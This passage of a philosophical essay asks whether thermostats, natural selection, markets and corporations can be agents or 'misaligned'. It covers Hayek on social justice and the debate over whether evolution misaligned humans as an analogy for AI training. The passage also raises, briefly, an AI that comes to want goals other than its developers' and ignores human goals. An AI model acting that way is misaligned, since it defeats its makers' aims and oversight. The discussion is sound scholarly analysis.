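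A thermostat meets the conditions in a minimal way, with a sensor, a setting and a switch. Natural selection doesn't meet them, because it has no state of its own that specifies how a population should be. Genes may carry information about the environments in which they spread, and some philosophers think genes represent the adult organism, but that would at most mean that organisms have representations.

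A market has something like representations, since the price of wheat responds to news about the harvest. But the price also rises when people want more bread, so a high price alone isn't enough to tell whether the harvest was bad. An agent has to keep its beliefs about the harvest separate from its desire for bread, so that it can learn it was wrong about the harvest and still want the same amount of bread.

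A corporation usually keeps its beliefs separate from its intentions. A bakery company, for example, records what its board believes about the business in sales figures and minutes, and what the board intends to do in a budget and a plan. The board can correct a mistake in the figures without changing the plan, or abandon the plan while still trusting the figures.

The harder problem is how a group can form consistent judgements at all. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to open a new shop. They agree that they should open it if there are enough customers and the company can borrow the money, but not otherwise.

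| | Enough customers? | Can it borrow the money? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but majorities vote that each condition holds and that the company should not open the shop. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that meets a few modest requirements can avoid such contradictions in every case. One requirement is that the rule treats every question in the same way, and a company can drop it. Its directors could vote only on the first two questions and let those answers settle the third. The shop would then open, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Or the chair could notice the contradiction and ask the directors to reconsider the loan.

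The baker and the fisher were also consistent individually but inconsistent together. Unlike a board, they have no chair or minutes, and nothing in the way they trade brings the inconsistency to anyone's attention. Neither of them has a reason to fix it. A board does, because next month it has to explain to the bank why a company with enough customers and a good loan isn't opening its shop.

The vote on the two conditions is a good reason to reject the simplest version of the view that a company is only its directors and managers, and that all the agency belongs to them. The company decides to open the shop although most of its directors would not, so an outsider who knew what each director thought about the shop, but not the company's procedure, would predict the decision wrongly. This doesn't show that a company has experiences or exists apart from people, and List and Pettit's conditions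 don't require either.

A company needs more than a board to count as an agent. If the sales staff work only for their bonuses and the managers hide bad news from the directors, the company's official judgements may have little influence on what it does. Veit notes that economists can treat households and firms as agents if conflict among their parts is low, which is essentially Okasha's unity of purpose. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) also treat organisms' agency as a matter of degree, which depends on the number and depth of the nested structures inside them. By that standard, a company whose board directs divisions, which direct shops, would probably have more agency than a market stall, although bad news can also get lost in a deep hierarchy.

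A market can acquire some agency if its members organize. If a town's bakers all join a guild that meets to discuss the harvest and set the price of bread, the guild may satisfy List and Pettit's conditions. If it does, it will be an agent in the way a company is, and the town's bread trade will be less of a market. Similarly, the company that runs a stock exchange can have plans for next year even though the trading on the exchange has none.

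### Changing what an action does

Psychologists who study animals can tell goal-directed behaviour from habit more directly, by changing what the behaviour achieves. Okasha describes two criteria proposed by Anthony Dickinson. The first is that an animal stops doing something when it no longer wants the result. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after an experimenter makes it dislike the food, it is acting from habit. The second is that the animal can learn when the result stops depending on one action and starts depending on another. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what.

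Such experiments can expose behaviour that only looks intelligent. Experiments found that Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, follow a simple rule about whether horizontal lines are in view when they take long detours around obstacles. The detours look planned because the spiders seem to study the route first and then lose sight of their prey on the way.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right to look for cheese. An investigator first lists the variables, such as the mouse's choice, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. The investigator then gives each variable a second variable, called its mechanism, which records how the first depends on the others. Next, the investigator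 changes the mechanisms one at a time, by making the floor more slippery or moving the cheese, and checks whether the mouse adopts a different rule for choosing when it has a chance to learn about the change. If its rule changes in the right pattern, the procedure labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal of that decision.

Once built, a thermostat fails the test for being an agent. If someone connects its switch to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. An engineer who had known about the air conditioner would have wired the thermostat differently, so the engineer and thermostat together would pass. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on what the investigator includes in it.

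Natural selection passes a slow version of the test for agency, which is whether a system changes its actions when their effects change. In the case of moths, we can treat the population's colour as selection's action. When soot made light-winged moths less likely to survive, the population became darker. But selection responds this way only to a trait's effects on the reproduction of the moths that have it, not to later harm to the species.

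When applied to markets, the procedure can identify several agents in one situation, and in the two-road example the natural result is that each driver is an agent. If a flood slowed the narrow road, some drivers would switch to the wide one. If cars on the narrow road instead began to give off fumes that made people in a nearby village ill, the drivers' choices would have a new effect, but they wouldn't change roads. Each driver adapts to changes in his own travel time, and the traffic as a whole doesn't adapt to anything else.

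A bakery company that learned its discounts had stopped attracting customers would drop them. It could even drop them because of a forecast, before losing any money. Natural selection can't act on a forecast, because it works only through what happens to variants that already exist.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or no for each decision. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, provide a score, which comes close to a mathematical version of Dennett's test. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, more or less reliably, than by guessing at random. For a single choice, the idea is:

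score = average of log₂(probability given the goal / probability given a random guess)

Suppose the mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5, while the best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives 0.9 to the side with the cheese and 0.1 to the other. The score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A mouse that went towards the cheese half the time would score 0.

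A thermostat that never makes a mistake scores the full 1 bit each time it switches the heating on or off, which is more than the mouse scores and more than most people would score on most of their goals. The score therefore measures how closely behaviour follows a goal, not how much of an agent something is. It also depends on which goal is chosen, so a mouse that always turns left looks aimless when scored on finding cheese but perfectly directed when scored on reaching the left-hand wall.

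A newer measure separates effort from ability. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully AI language models use their abilities on a task they have been given. They measured each model on parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, estimated from this how well it should do on the whole task, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models did worse than estimated. One could make the same comparison for a company whose staff can open ten shops a year but open only four. It is hard to see how one could make it for natural selection, which has no abilities to hold back.

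*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that, in a certain class of simple environments, any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, which an investigator could recover from the agent's choices. The proof doesn't extend to agents that pursue only the immediate outcome. Natural selection is more like these agents, since only reproduction in the present generation affects which genes spread. So we can't conclude that natural selection must have had a model of the world because it produced eyes and wings.

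Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure agency without first choosing a frame of reference. This means deciding where the system ends and what counts as its goal. For example, whether a thermostat counts as an agent may depend on whether the system includes its engineer. Some frames are still better than others because they give much better predictions.

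### Five cases and a partial pass

| Case | Intentional stance | List and Pettit's conditions | Causal test | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely; a wiring diagram does as well | Yes, minimally | No, once built | High, for one temperature |
| Natural selection | Mostly no | No | Partly, for effects on present reproduction | High in steady surroundings, with no lasting goal |
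| Market | Partly; prices work a little like beliefs | Representations of a kind, no motivations | Finds many agents, not one | Depends on the market |
| Corporation | Usually yes | Yes, if its procedures work | Yes, if its procedures work | Varies between firms |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies with the person and goal |

The thermostat does better than natural selection on two of the tests, though natural selection has produced things far more complicated than a thermostat. None of the tests measures power or ingenuity, so a very powerful optimizer can be a very poor agent. Anyone who finds the thermostat's result absurd is probably thinking of those qualities.

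When an optimizer passes only part of the test for agency, people may rely on the predictions that part supports. A doctor can treat bacteria as though they were looking for a way around a second antibiotic, and expect them to evolve resistance if she uses it carelessly, but she can't expect them to hold back a useful mutation until she has run out of drugs. A regulator can expect some firm to exploit a gap in a new rule, because many firms are looking for one. He would be wrong to infer that the market had planned for the gap or would defend it collectively, unless the firms had formed an association to do so.

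In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets two requirements for any scientific account of agency in organisms: causal location and explanatory indispensability. They are also useful outside biology. In the market for bread, the wants and plans are located in the bakers and their customers, and once an economist has described these people and the prices they face, treating the market as a further agent explains nothing more. Some of what happens in the bakery company, however, depends on its minutes, budget and voting rule, and an economist who left these out would give a wrong account of the new shop.

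A corporation with working procedures can therefore be misaligned by motive in roughly the way a person can, since we can make claims about what it is trying to do, and those claims can be wrong. But it only partly qualifies as an agent, so we can speak of its plans and its beliefs about flour, but not of its greed, if greed is supposed to be a feeling.

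## Whether an outcome nobody intended can be at fault

A market can ruin a baker even when no person or company has done anything wrong. Political philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether such a result can still be unjust. Their dispute bears directly on whether a market can be misaligned, because calling something "unjust" or "misaligned" implies a fault, and here it is unclear who or what is at fault.

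### Hayek's argument

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody can sensibly call a market's results unjust. Suppose a new bakery sells cheaper bread and the old baker across the street goes bankrupt. The customers wanted cheap bread, the new baker wanted customers, and none of them was trying to ruin anyone. If the old baker complains of injustice, Hayek's reply is to ask who has been unjust to her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

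1. Only human conduct can be just or unjust. A state of affairs can be so only if somebody is responsible for bringing it about or allowing it.
2. In a market, each person's income depends on the separate choices of a great many others, and nobody intended or foresaw what any particular person would get.
3. Nobody has the power or the duty to make sure that a particular person gets a particular income.
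4. So nobody is responsible for how a market distributes income.
5. So calling that distribution unjust is a category mistake.

Hayek reasoned in the same way about nature. He thought that calling it unjust for a child to be born with a disease made sense only as a complaint against a personal creator. A bare fact, in his view, can be good or bad but not just or unjust. He allowed that a government can be unjust because, unlike a society, it is an organization that acts. He compared the market to a game of skill and luck, in which the players can insist that nobody cheats but not that the results be just.

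He conceded that many market rewards would be very unjust if somebody had handed them out deliberately, and he thought it a misfortune that popular writers defended free enterprise by saying it rewards the deserving. In his view, pay shows people where others want their work, so some will suffer undeserved disappointments. If the town guaranteed the old baker's income, she would have no reason to stop baking bread that fewer people want to buy.

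### Keeping the rules is something people do

Lister (2011), in *The ‘Mirage’ of Social Justice*, traces a gap in the argument to a shift in Hayek's book. Hayek first says that a state of affairs can be unjust if somebody is responsible for *allowing* it. Two pages later, he says that only situations somebody deliberately created can be unjust. Suppose a legislature could relieve the old baker's poverty and has a duty to do so. By Hayek's earlier statement, her poverty is then unjust even though nobody intended it. Hayek therefore has to show that the legislature has no such duty, and the lack of intent doesn't show that.

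People can also change a market's rules without abolishing the market. Lister cites examples from the political theorist David Miller, including laws against discrimination in hiring, laws on the rights of landlords and tenants, and bans on price-fixing. Such laws change who does well. Hayek wrote that "we consent to retain, and agree to enforce" the rules of the market because they have greatly improved everyone's chances. Retaining and enforcing rules is conduct, so by Hayek's first premise it can be just or unjust.

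Hayek's defence would be that nobody can foresee what the rules will do. The British political philosopher Raymond Plant (2010), in *The Neo-liberal State*, replies that people can be responsible for results they could foresee but didn't intend, since otherwise there would be no crime of manslaughter. He thinks much about markets is foreseeable, including that people who enter with the least money and skill will, on the whole, come out with the least. Defenders of markets make forecasts too, such as that more competition will lower prices. Plant also quotes the economist Amartya Sen's point that trade depends on prediction. A butcher can predict that a sale will benefit both him and the customer, which is partly why both can rely on the arrangement.

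These forecasts are about groups, and Michael Novak, a defender of markets, objected that responsibility requires somebody to foresee a specific outcome for an identified person. Plant answers that this requirement would also defeat the usual case for markets, because someone who says that a freer rental market will help tenants can't name the tenants. Nor is a man who throws bricks off a roof into a crowd excused because he doesn't know whom he will hit. Hayek had accepted the same point about ordinary laws. He wrote that lawmakers deciding whether to prohibit a kind of action have to consider the harm it will do in some number of cases, without knowing which.

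The comparison with manslaughter still doesn't establish Plant's conclusion, because foreseeing a harm isn't enough to make someone at fault for it. A surgeon who performs a hundred risky operations can foresee that some of her patients will die, but she does nothing wrong if the operation is each patient's best chance. A legislature that permits competition can similarly foresee bankruptcies. To show that it acts unjustly, a critic also has to show that other rules would prevent the harm without causing something worse. Plant partly includes this condition, since he calls the results unjust when people could do something about them.

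That moves the argument from the meaning of a word to the effects of different rules, where Lister thinks it always belonged. Hayek believed that a government trying to settle who gets what would have to control more and more of people's lives, until little freedom was left. Steven Lukes (1997), in *Social Justice*, likewise distinguishes six claims in Hayek's argument. Only one is that social justice is meaningless. Others, such as that nobody could achieve it and that trying would destroy liberty, could be challenged with evidence.

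Lister finds the predicted slide into totalitarianism implausible. Hayek himself supported a minimum income for people who can't earn enough in the market. He thought this was different from social justice because it sets a floor and doesn't try to arrange everyone's relative position. But he accepted that people might feel a clear moral duty to provide it. Plant points out that Hayek says this without asking how the poor became poor, although his whole argument against social justice depended on how market results come about.

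Plant and Lukes also have a reply that doesn't depend on foresight. Plant borrows Sen's case of two people in a river, one who was pushed and one who fell. A bystander who could easily pull either of them out ought to do so, and it would be odd to say that only the person who was pushed has a claim on his help. Lukes similarly holds that it can be unjust to leave people in need, even if nobody intended or foresaw their situation. According to Cowen (2020), Adam Tebble makes the related point that even if it is meaningless to call market results unjust, it can be meaningful to ask whether justice requires people to correct them.

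This makes the bystander's refusal wrong, which Hayek's first premise allows, but it doesn't make the fall into the river unjust. How many misfortunes people have a duty to remedy depends on what they are able to do. Plant quotes the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's hope that evils like starvation will gradually come to be counted as political failures rather than natural misfortunes. Once a cheap treatment exists for a genetic disease, a government that withholds it may be acting unjustly toward sick children, but the mutation that causes the disease is no more unjust than before.

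Hayek can still draw the narrower conclusion that the new baker having more than the old one doesn't by itself show that anybody has been unjust. In *Hayekian Social Justice*, Vallier distinguishes "local" judgements about specific results like this one from "holistic" judgements about the principles of a whole social order, and argues that Hayek's objection applies only to the local kind. Even *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023), a chapter in *Is Social Justice Just?*, accepts that a thorough critique of social justice has to deal with rules that predictably favour some groups over others.

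### Responsibility without blame

The replies to Hayek put the fault on whoever maintains the rules, but that is harder to identify in a world market, where no single legislature makes them. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, uses the clothing trade as an example. The department store J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which spread the work among many small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. At the far end of such supply chains, people as young as 13 or 14 often work 10 to 16 hours a day in hot, unsafe rooms.

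Everyone in the garment supply chain can blame someone else for low wages. The factory owner says that if he raised wages, the exporter would take the order elsewhere. The exporter is under pressure from the big brands. The government says that if it enforced its labour laws, the factories would move to a poorer country. Wages often make up less than 6% of a garment's price, so doubling the pay of everyone who sewed a £20 shirt would often add less than £1.20 to its price if other costs stayed the same. But a factory that did this alone might lose all its orders.

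Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when the combined actions of many people and institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or access to plenty. The people involved may only be pursuing ordinary aims within accepted rules. She grants that many of the workers may be better off than if they had stayed in the countryside. An outcome can improve on what came before and still be unjust in her sense, because she asks whether people work together on fair terms.

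Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, we look for someone who knowingly and voluntarily caused a harm, and we treat the harm as a departure from normal conditions. This fits a manager who hires thugs to beat workers, and Young wants people to keep blaming such managers. But punishing one manager leaves the next factory under the same pressure, and the normal conditions in this trade are part of the problem. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. Shoppers have some of this responsibility even though they aren't guilty of anything, and people with more power over the conditions have more.

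This account depends heavily on what "connection" means, since in a modern economy almost everyone is connected to almost everything. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) sets out to clarify the term. Blame is also hard to exclude. If a brand could easily help to organize higher wages across the trade and refuses for twenty years, people will reasonably blame it. Young's distinction can still hold, because they would be blaming the brand for its refusal, not for causing the original harm.

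Structural injustice can occur without a wrongdoer, but only where people could change the structure by acting together. Each tree in a forest has to grow a trunk because the others do, which puts it in much the same position as the factories. But trees can't agree to stay short, so none of them is failing to meet a responsibility.

### Whether a market can dominate

Young's definition mentions domination, and philosophers disagree about whether that requires an agent. In the republican tradition, which Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett defend, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, whether or not he uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains what it is to be a dominated person by starting from particular choices. A baker, for example, may have to choose whether to open on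 Sundays. If her landlord can forbid her to close, he dominates her in that choice even if he never mentions it. If she opens because she would otherwise lose her customers to her rivals, nobody has forbidden her to close or could give her permission to.

Bryan notes in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Pettit and Lovett treat free exchange in a competitive market as a model case of the absence of domination. They have a good reason, because a worker with only one possible employer has to put up with his moods, while a worker with ten can leave. Bryan nevertheless argues that there is arbitrary power in the labour market. The political theorist William Clare Roberts, who draws on Marx, also thinks that markets dominate people. He said in an interview with C. J. Polychroniou that the market's impersonal domination transforms the other kinds of domination people experience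 and makes capitalist exploitation quite unlike other forms.

Competition affects the two complaints differently. In a competitive trade, an employer can't easily bully workers who are free to leave, but he can't pay them much above the going rate either. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether the pressure on him is only a constraint, like bad weather, or a kind of subjection.

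The best argument that markets subject people is that market pressure, unlike weather, consists of what other people do, and people could regulate it. But then the complaint depends on people having the power to regulate the market and not using it, which makes it another version of the reply to Hayek. Lazar-Gillard suggests a reasonable compromise in which only people can dominate, but anyone who cares about domination should look much more at its structural and impersonal causes, which can include markets, than at individual dominators.

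### Bad, defective, malfunctioning and wrong

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "something is wrong with it" as one judgment, when it can mean at least four things: that it is bad, like an earthquake; defective for a purpose, like a blunt knife; malfunctioning, like a heart that doesn't pump; or morally wrong, like a theft.

Calling something bad requires only a standard to judge it by. By such a standard, natural selection and markets can both be bad or do bad things to people, and Hayek never denied this.

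A knife can be defective only because people make or use knives to cut. The object need not have been designed for its use, since a stone can be a poor hammer. A market can be defective in the same way if people keep it for a purpose. Hayek described such a purpose when he wrote that people allowed market institutions to continue because these improved most people's prospects of meeting their needs. If a town keeps its bread market for that reason and half the town goes hungry, the market serves that purpose badly. Nobody uses natural selection in the wild for a purpose, so it can't be defective in this way. But a chemist who improves an enzyme by mutating it and keeping the best versions is using selection, and she may find it a poor tool for the job.

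Malfunction looks like a more promising source of a standard that nobody has to hold. A stopped heart seems to be failing at something, whatever anybody thinks about it. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain this by the heart's history. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander defends the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it. Her fuller definition, quoted in Buller's *Etiological Theories*, refers to what traits of that type contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Our ancestors left more descendants because their hearts pumped, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product.

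On the historical view, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did and not on what it can do now. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that accounts without history don't deal adequately with parts that can't do their job. *Rethinking Functions* (2024), a reply to the historical view, disagrees. It defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction, and holds that selection helps explain how functions become stable but isn't part of what a function is. Millikan thinks it pointless to argue over which analysis is *the* correct one.

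Neither account gives natural selection a function. On the historical view, it would have to be copied from earlier selection processes that survived because of something they did, and it has no such ancestors. On the rival view, it would have to contribute to the goals of an organism it is part of, and it isn't part of one. Both accounts set standards for hearts and eyes, which natural selection produced, but not for natural selection itself. When a gene that gets into more than its fair share of sperm drives a population extinct, the result is bad for the population, but natural selection has not malfunctioned.

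The immune system is an exception. When we catch an infection, immune cells that bind well to the germ multiply, while others die off. This selection process can malfunction by multiplying cells that attack the body's own tissue. But it has a function because it helped our ancestors survive infections, which makes it a product of natural selection, like the heart.

Markets might have a function in a similar way. Lister explains that Hayek thought social rules had survived a kind of selection, because groups with useful rules tended to outlast groups without them. Millikan's theory isn't limited to organs, so if Hayek was right, market rules could have the function of doing whatever helped those groups last. This would be an odd standard for a critic to adopt. Lister observes that competition between groups can favour very unpleasant rules and that slavery was common in history, so slavery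 might have a function on the same grounds. Proper functioning can also harm others, as when a fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass and a sheep eats the ant.

Only agents can do wrong, because wrongdoing requires someone who could have acted otherwise and whom others can hold to account. This rules out natural selection and a market as a whole. A baker can do wrong, as can a company with working procedures or legislators who keep a harmful rule when they could replace it with a better one.

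| Verdict | What it requires | Natural selection | A market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Somebody's standard | Yes | Yes |
| Defective for a purpose | Somebody who makes, keeps or uses it for something | Only where people use it | Yes, if people keep it for a purpose |
| Malfunctioning | A function, from its history or its place in an organism | No | Perhaps, if its rules spread because of what they did |
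| Wrong | An agent who could have acted otherwise | No | No, though people in it can do wrong |

Without an agent, "misaligned" can mean that a process is bad by a stated standard. On outcome-based definitions, it also means that the process keeps pushing towards the bad result. It can also mean that a process is defective for a purpose, if somebody uses or keeps the process for that purpose. It can't mean that natural selection is malfunctioning, or that natural selection or a market is doing wrong.

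Calling something misaligned can easily imply an accusation, because in ordinary use the word describes AI systems that people suspect of working against them. Someone who calls the bread market misaligned after the old baker goes bankrupt may mean only that her poverty is bad, or that the market is failing to do what the town keeps it for. If he also thinks the baker has been wronged, he has to say which people could have changed the rules, what rules they could have adopted instead, and why they should have done so.

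## Whether evolution misaligned humans

People who say "evolution misaligned humans" could mean that humans don't pursue reproduction, which natural selection favoured in their ancestors; that evolution wanted something from humans and failed to get it; or that evolution left humans with drives that make their own lives worse.

Only the second of these claims requires evolution to be an agent. Suppose two planets have exactly the same history of births and deaths. Nobody was in charge on one of them, but on the other a hidden breeder decided which apes reproduced, because she wanted creatures that would try to have as many descendants as possible. People on both planets use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them, so the first and third claims are equally true on both. The second is true only on the planet with the breeder, because only she wanted anything from the apes.

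Human evolution had no breeder, and natural selection does badly on tests of agency, so the second reading fails if we take it literally. The other two readings depend on evidence about people.

### The argument from contraception

Soares made the first reading well known as part of an argument about AI. He repeated it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute where Soares works. The argument goes roughly as follows:

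1. For millions of years, natural selection favoured whichever of our ancestors did most to spread their genes.
2. Those ancestors couldn't reason about genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings that was enough.
3. Humans became clever enough to reason about genes, but they went on wanting food and sex for their own sake, and they invented condoms.
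4. So a process that selects hard for one thing can produce a clever agent that wants another, and the difference may not matter much until the agent has new options.
5. Developers also make AIs by selecting for behaviour they like, so a clever AI may end up wanting something else too.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave food as another example of the fourth step. A taste for sweet and fatty things led people to eat well until they invented foods like Oreos.

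*A lot of people want kids*, from the book's website, adds some evidence for the third step. Sperm banks pay their donors, whereas people trying to spread their genes would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for chances to donate, and most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children.

### Cannell counts people

Jacob Cannell started the dispute in 2023 with *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species. By this measure, he says, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruined cities of clever dinosaurs or elephants, and nobody has. But there would also be no ruins if humans were the first species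 on Earth clever enough to build cities.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he restates this using the two utility functions from his formula for alignment. For about ten thousand years, human brains have changed the world to increase B(w), the brain's utility function. The resulting world scores extremely well on E(w), which he takes to be evolution's utility function. So any difference between the two functions can't have done much harm so far.

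TechneMarke objected that Cannell was counting the wrong thing, because selection within a species favours genes that gain a larger *share* of the gene pool, whatever happens to its total size. A gene can therefore spread while lowering everyone's reproduction, as selfishness does in Gardner's example, even if the species dies out as a result. TechneMarke accepted that share and total roughly coincide while a species is expanding into empty territory, but only until the territory is full.

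Cannell replied that selection among larger groups works against such genes. TechneMarke thought this was much weaker than selection within a species. We also can't infer much about genes' relative shares from human population growth. If every couple had four surviving children, the population would double each generation without any couple increasing its genes' share relative to another's.

TechneMarke also objects that people developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and that these only happened to keep more children alive. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more food and better tools, so this kind of success doesn't show which goal people had. Similarly, a good supply of eggs doesn't show that a farm manager is honest, because a manager who plans to steal the egg money also wants the hens to lay.

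Cannell argued that calling human success temporary is circular, because it assumes the future failure in dispute. His objection is right when applied to predictions of population collapse. But TechneMarke replied that what people say and feel they want is already evidence about their intentions.

### What people are trying to do

TechneMarke's evidence is mostly about whether people intend to spread their genes. Few men are very interested in donating sperm. Many people have sex while carefully avoiding pregnancy, even though they could raise a child. And he would be revolted by a future in which every human was a copy of him, although that would spread his genes about as widely as possible.

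Cannell answered that failing to reproduce is normal, since in many species only a small fraction of individuals manage it. He said it makes no difference to selection whether an individual died young or chose not to breed. That is true for predicting which genes will spread. But a man who has a vasectomy at thirty is trying to avoid having children, unlike a child who dies at ten.

He also pointed out that some people do try to spread their genes. Some men go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and a few have committed crimes to do it. TechneMarke accepted these cases and added Genghis Khan and women who freely choose to have a dozen children. He rejected Cannell's suggestion of Elon Musk, because a man with Musk's resources who was trying to spread his genes could have far more children by donating sperm.

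Cannell's best point is that a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can't work out how each meal or friendship will affect the spread of its owner's genes. A collection of drives that usually lead to offspring may therefore be the best design available. This seems right, but it supports the first reading, because it explains why people pursue things other than fitness.

Soares gives a thought experiment that avoids this limit. Suppose someone offered to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would accept, but Soares expects most people would refuse.

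The book's website describes a more extreme case, a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every disease without changing who they are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually want it, which suggests to them that people care about children and not about genes.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that this confuses two meanings of "gene": a stretch of DNA and a unit of heredity. Selection acts on heredity. An animal that packed ten extra copies of its DNA into every cell would not be any fitter. So if the treated children still passed on their parents' traits by some other means, their parents would have lost nothing that selection favours.

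That is a good correction, and it makes the treatment a poor test. Adoption is a better test, because many adoptive parents love their children as much as other parents do, without passing on their own traits by either route.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that most humans are "somewhat" aligned, since they want a future with many people like themselves. But a childless woman can want that as much as anyone, and other people's children can satisfy her wish. Selection favours gene variants that outcompete their rivals, and hardly anyone wants humanity to survive mainly so that their own variants can outnumber their neighbours'.

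### TechneMarke's concession

TechneMarke eventually called humans "selection-misaligned" and reserved "values-misaligned" for agents whose makers have goals of their own. He drew this distinction because, in his view, evolution has no utility function in the sense that matters for agents, which is a ranking of long-run futures that something uses to plan and act.

Cannell replied that every optimizer pushes the world in some direction, and that this direction is its utility function. He noted that computer simulations of evolution even include a fitness function by design. But a programmer writes that function, and the programmer is an agent who can be disappointed by the results. Nobody writes a fitness function for wild animals, and the three strains of bacteria show that selection can have a direction at each moment without producing an overall ranking.

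The concession somewhat weakens Soares's argument. Evolution would be a worrying precedent for anyone who wants to make an intelligent agent if it had tried to pass on its goal and failed. But if evolution never had a goal, it never tried to pass one on, so we can't learn from its history how often such attempts fail.

The first four steps still hold, because they concern only what selection favoured and what people want. TechneMarke thinks the comparison with AI also holds. He compares reproductive success with the criteria developers use day to day to decide which changes to keep, rather than with everything they value. Whether the fifth step follows then depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection.

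When there is a maker, an agent can be selection-aligned but values-misaligned with the maker. Suppose the owner of a bakery chain wants satisfied customers but promotes the managers who sell the most. If the managers therefore come to care only about sales, they are selection-aligned, because they pursue what the promotions rewarded. They are also values-misaligned with the owner if they pursue sales at the customers' expense.

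Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He says people still wouldn't care if evolution could shout at them to stick to their genes. An AI might similarly decide that humans are too inconsistent to have clear goals, and ignore whatever goals they do have. He is right that learning about a selection criterion gives nobody a reason to adopt it. Darwin's readers, for example, didn't start trying to have as many children as possible. But this is more evidence for the first reading, and it doesn't show that evolution was a maker that tried and failed.

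### Which evolution and which humans

Whether humans are selection-misaligned also depends on which process we mean. TechneMarke distinguishes evolution in general, in which patterns that tend to become more common do so, from the line of descent from the first living things to humans. He applies the term only to the second, because most of the selection that shaped humans happened along that line.

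Broader definitions make misalignment hard to find. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* suggests that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, and that humans are surprisingly well aligned with it. One reader of the dialogue argued that nobody can be misaligned with natural selection, because it is just what happens. That reader is correct if X means "whatever turns out to last", but by that definition a granite boulder is aligned too. We have to describe X independently of how things turned out to say anything interesting about alignment with it.

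Cannell preferred to judge humanity as a whole. He compared it to a large corporation, which mainly pursues profit even if most of its innovations come from competition inside the firm. But unlike a species, a corporation has managers who can change its internal rules when they start to cost money.

He also argued that a population can be well aligned when most of its members are not, because their differences cancel out. Suppose each of N people gives a weight of 0.1 to having descendants and a weight of 1 to some private aim, and that the private aims point in random directions. Their combined efforts are then roughly:

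- towards descendants: 0.1 × N
- towards everything else: √N

With 100 people, the effort towards descendants and the net effort towards everything else both come to 10. With a million, the effort towards descendants is 100,000 and the rest is only about 1,000. This works only if people's private aims are random. But many people want sex without pregnancy, and many want more free time. These shared aims don't cancel out, so the effort towards them grows as fast as the number of people.

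Cannell accepts that the argument doesn't cover an individual with enormous power. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that if one medieval person had taken over the world by magic, the resulting world would still have scored reasonably well on fitness. He considers the remaining 10% to 50% a serious risk of disaster.

A further question is whether X has to stay the same. Sotala objected in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that the traits selection favours keep changing. Humans look well aligned if X is a list of those traits, because they still like sweet food, sex, friends and children, but not if X is leaving more descendants than one's rivals. TechneMarke uses the second definition, and he needs this criterion to hold only while the drives are forming. A liking for ripe fruit had to help our ancestors leave more descendants long enough for the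 liking to spread, but it can remain after it has stopped helping.

Misalignment would be very common if the term applied to every animal. A small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick, for example, is pursuing something other than its own fitness, without any concept of fitness. TechneMarke avoids this by reserving the term for agents with a general ability to plan, like humans, who can understand fitness and decide against it. But humans are then the only clear case we know of, and one case is little evidence for a claim about what selection usually produces.

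### Genomes, children and dogs

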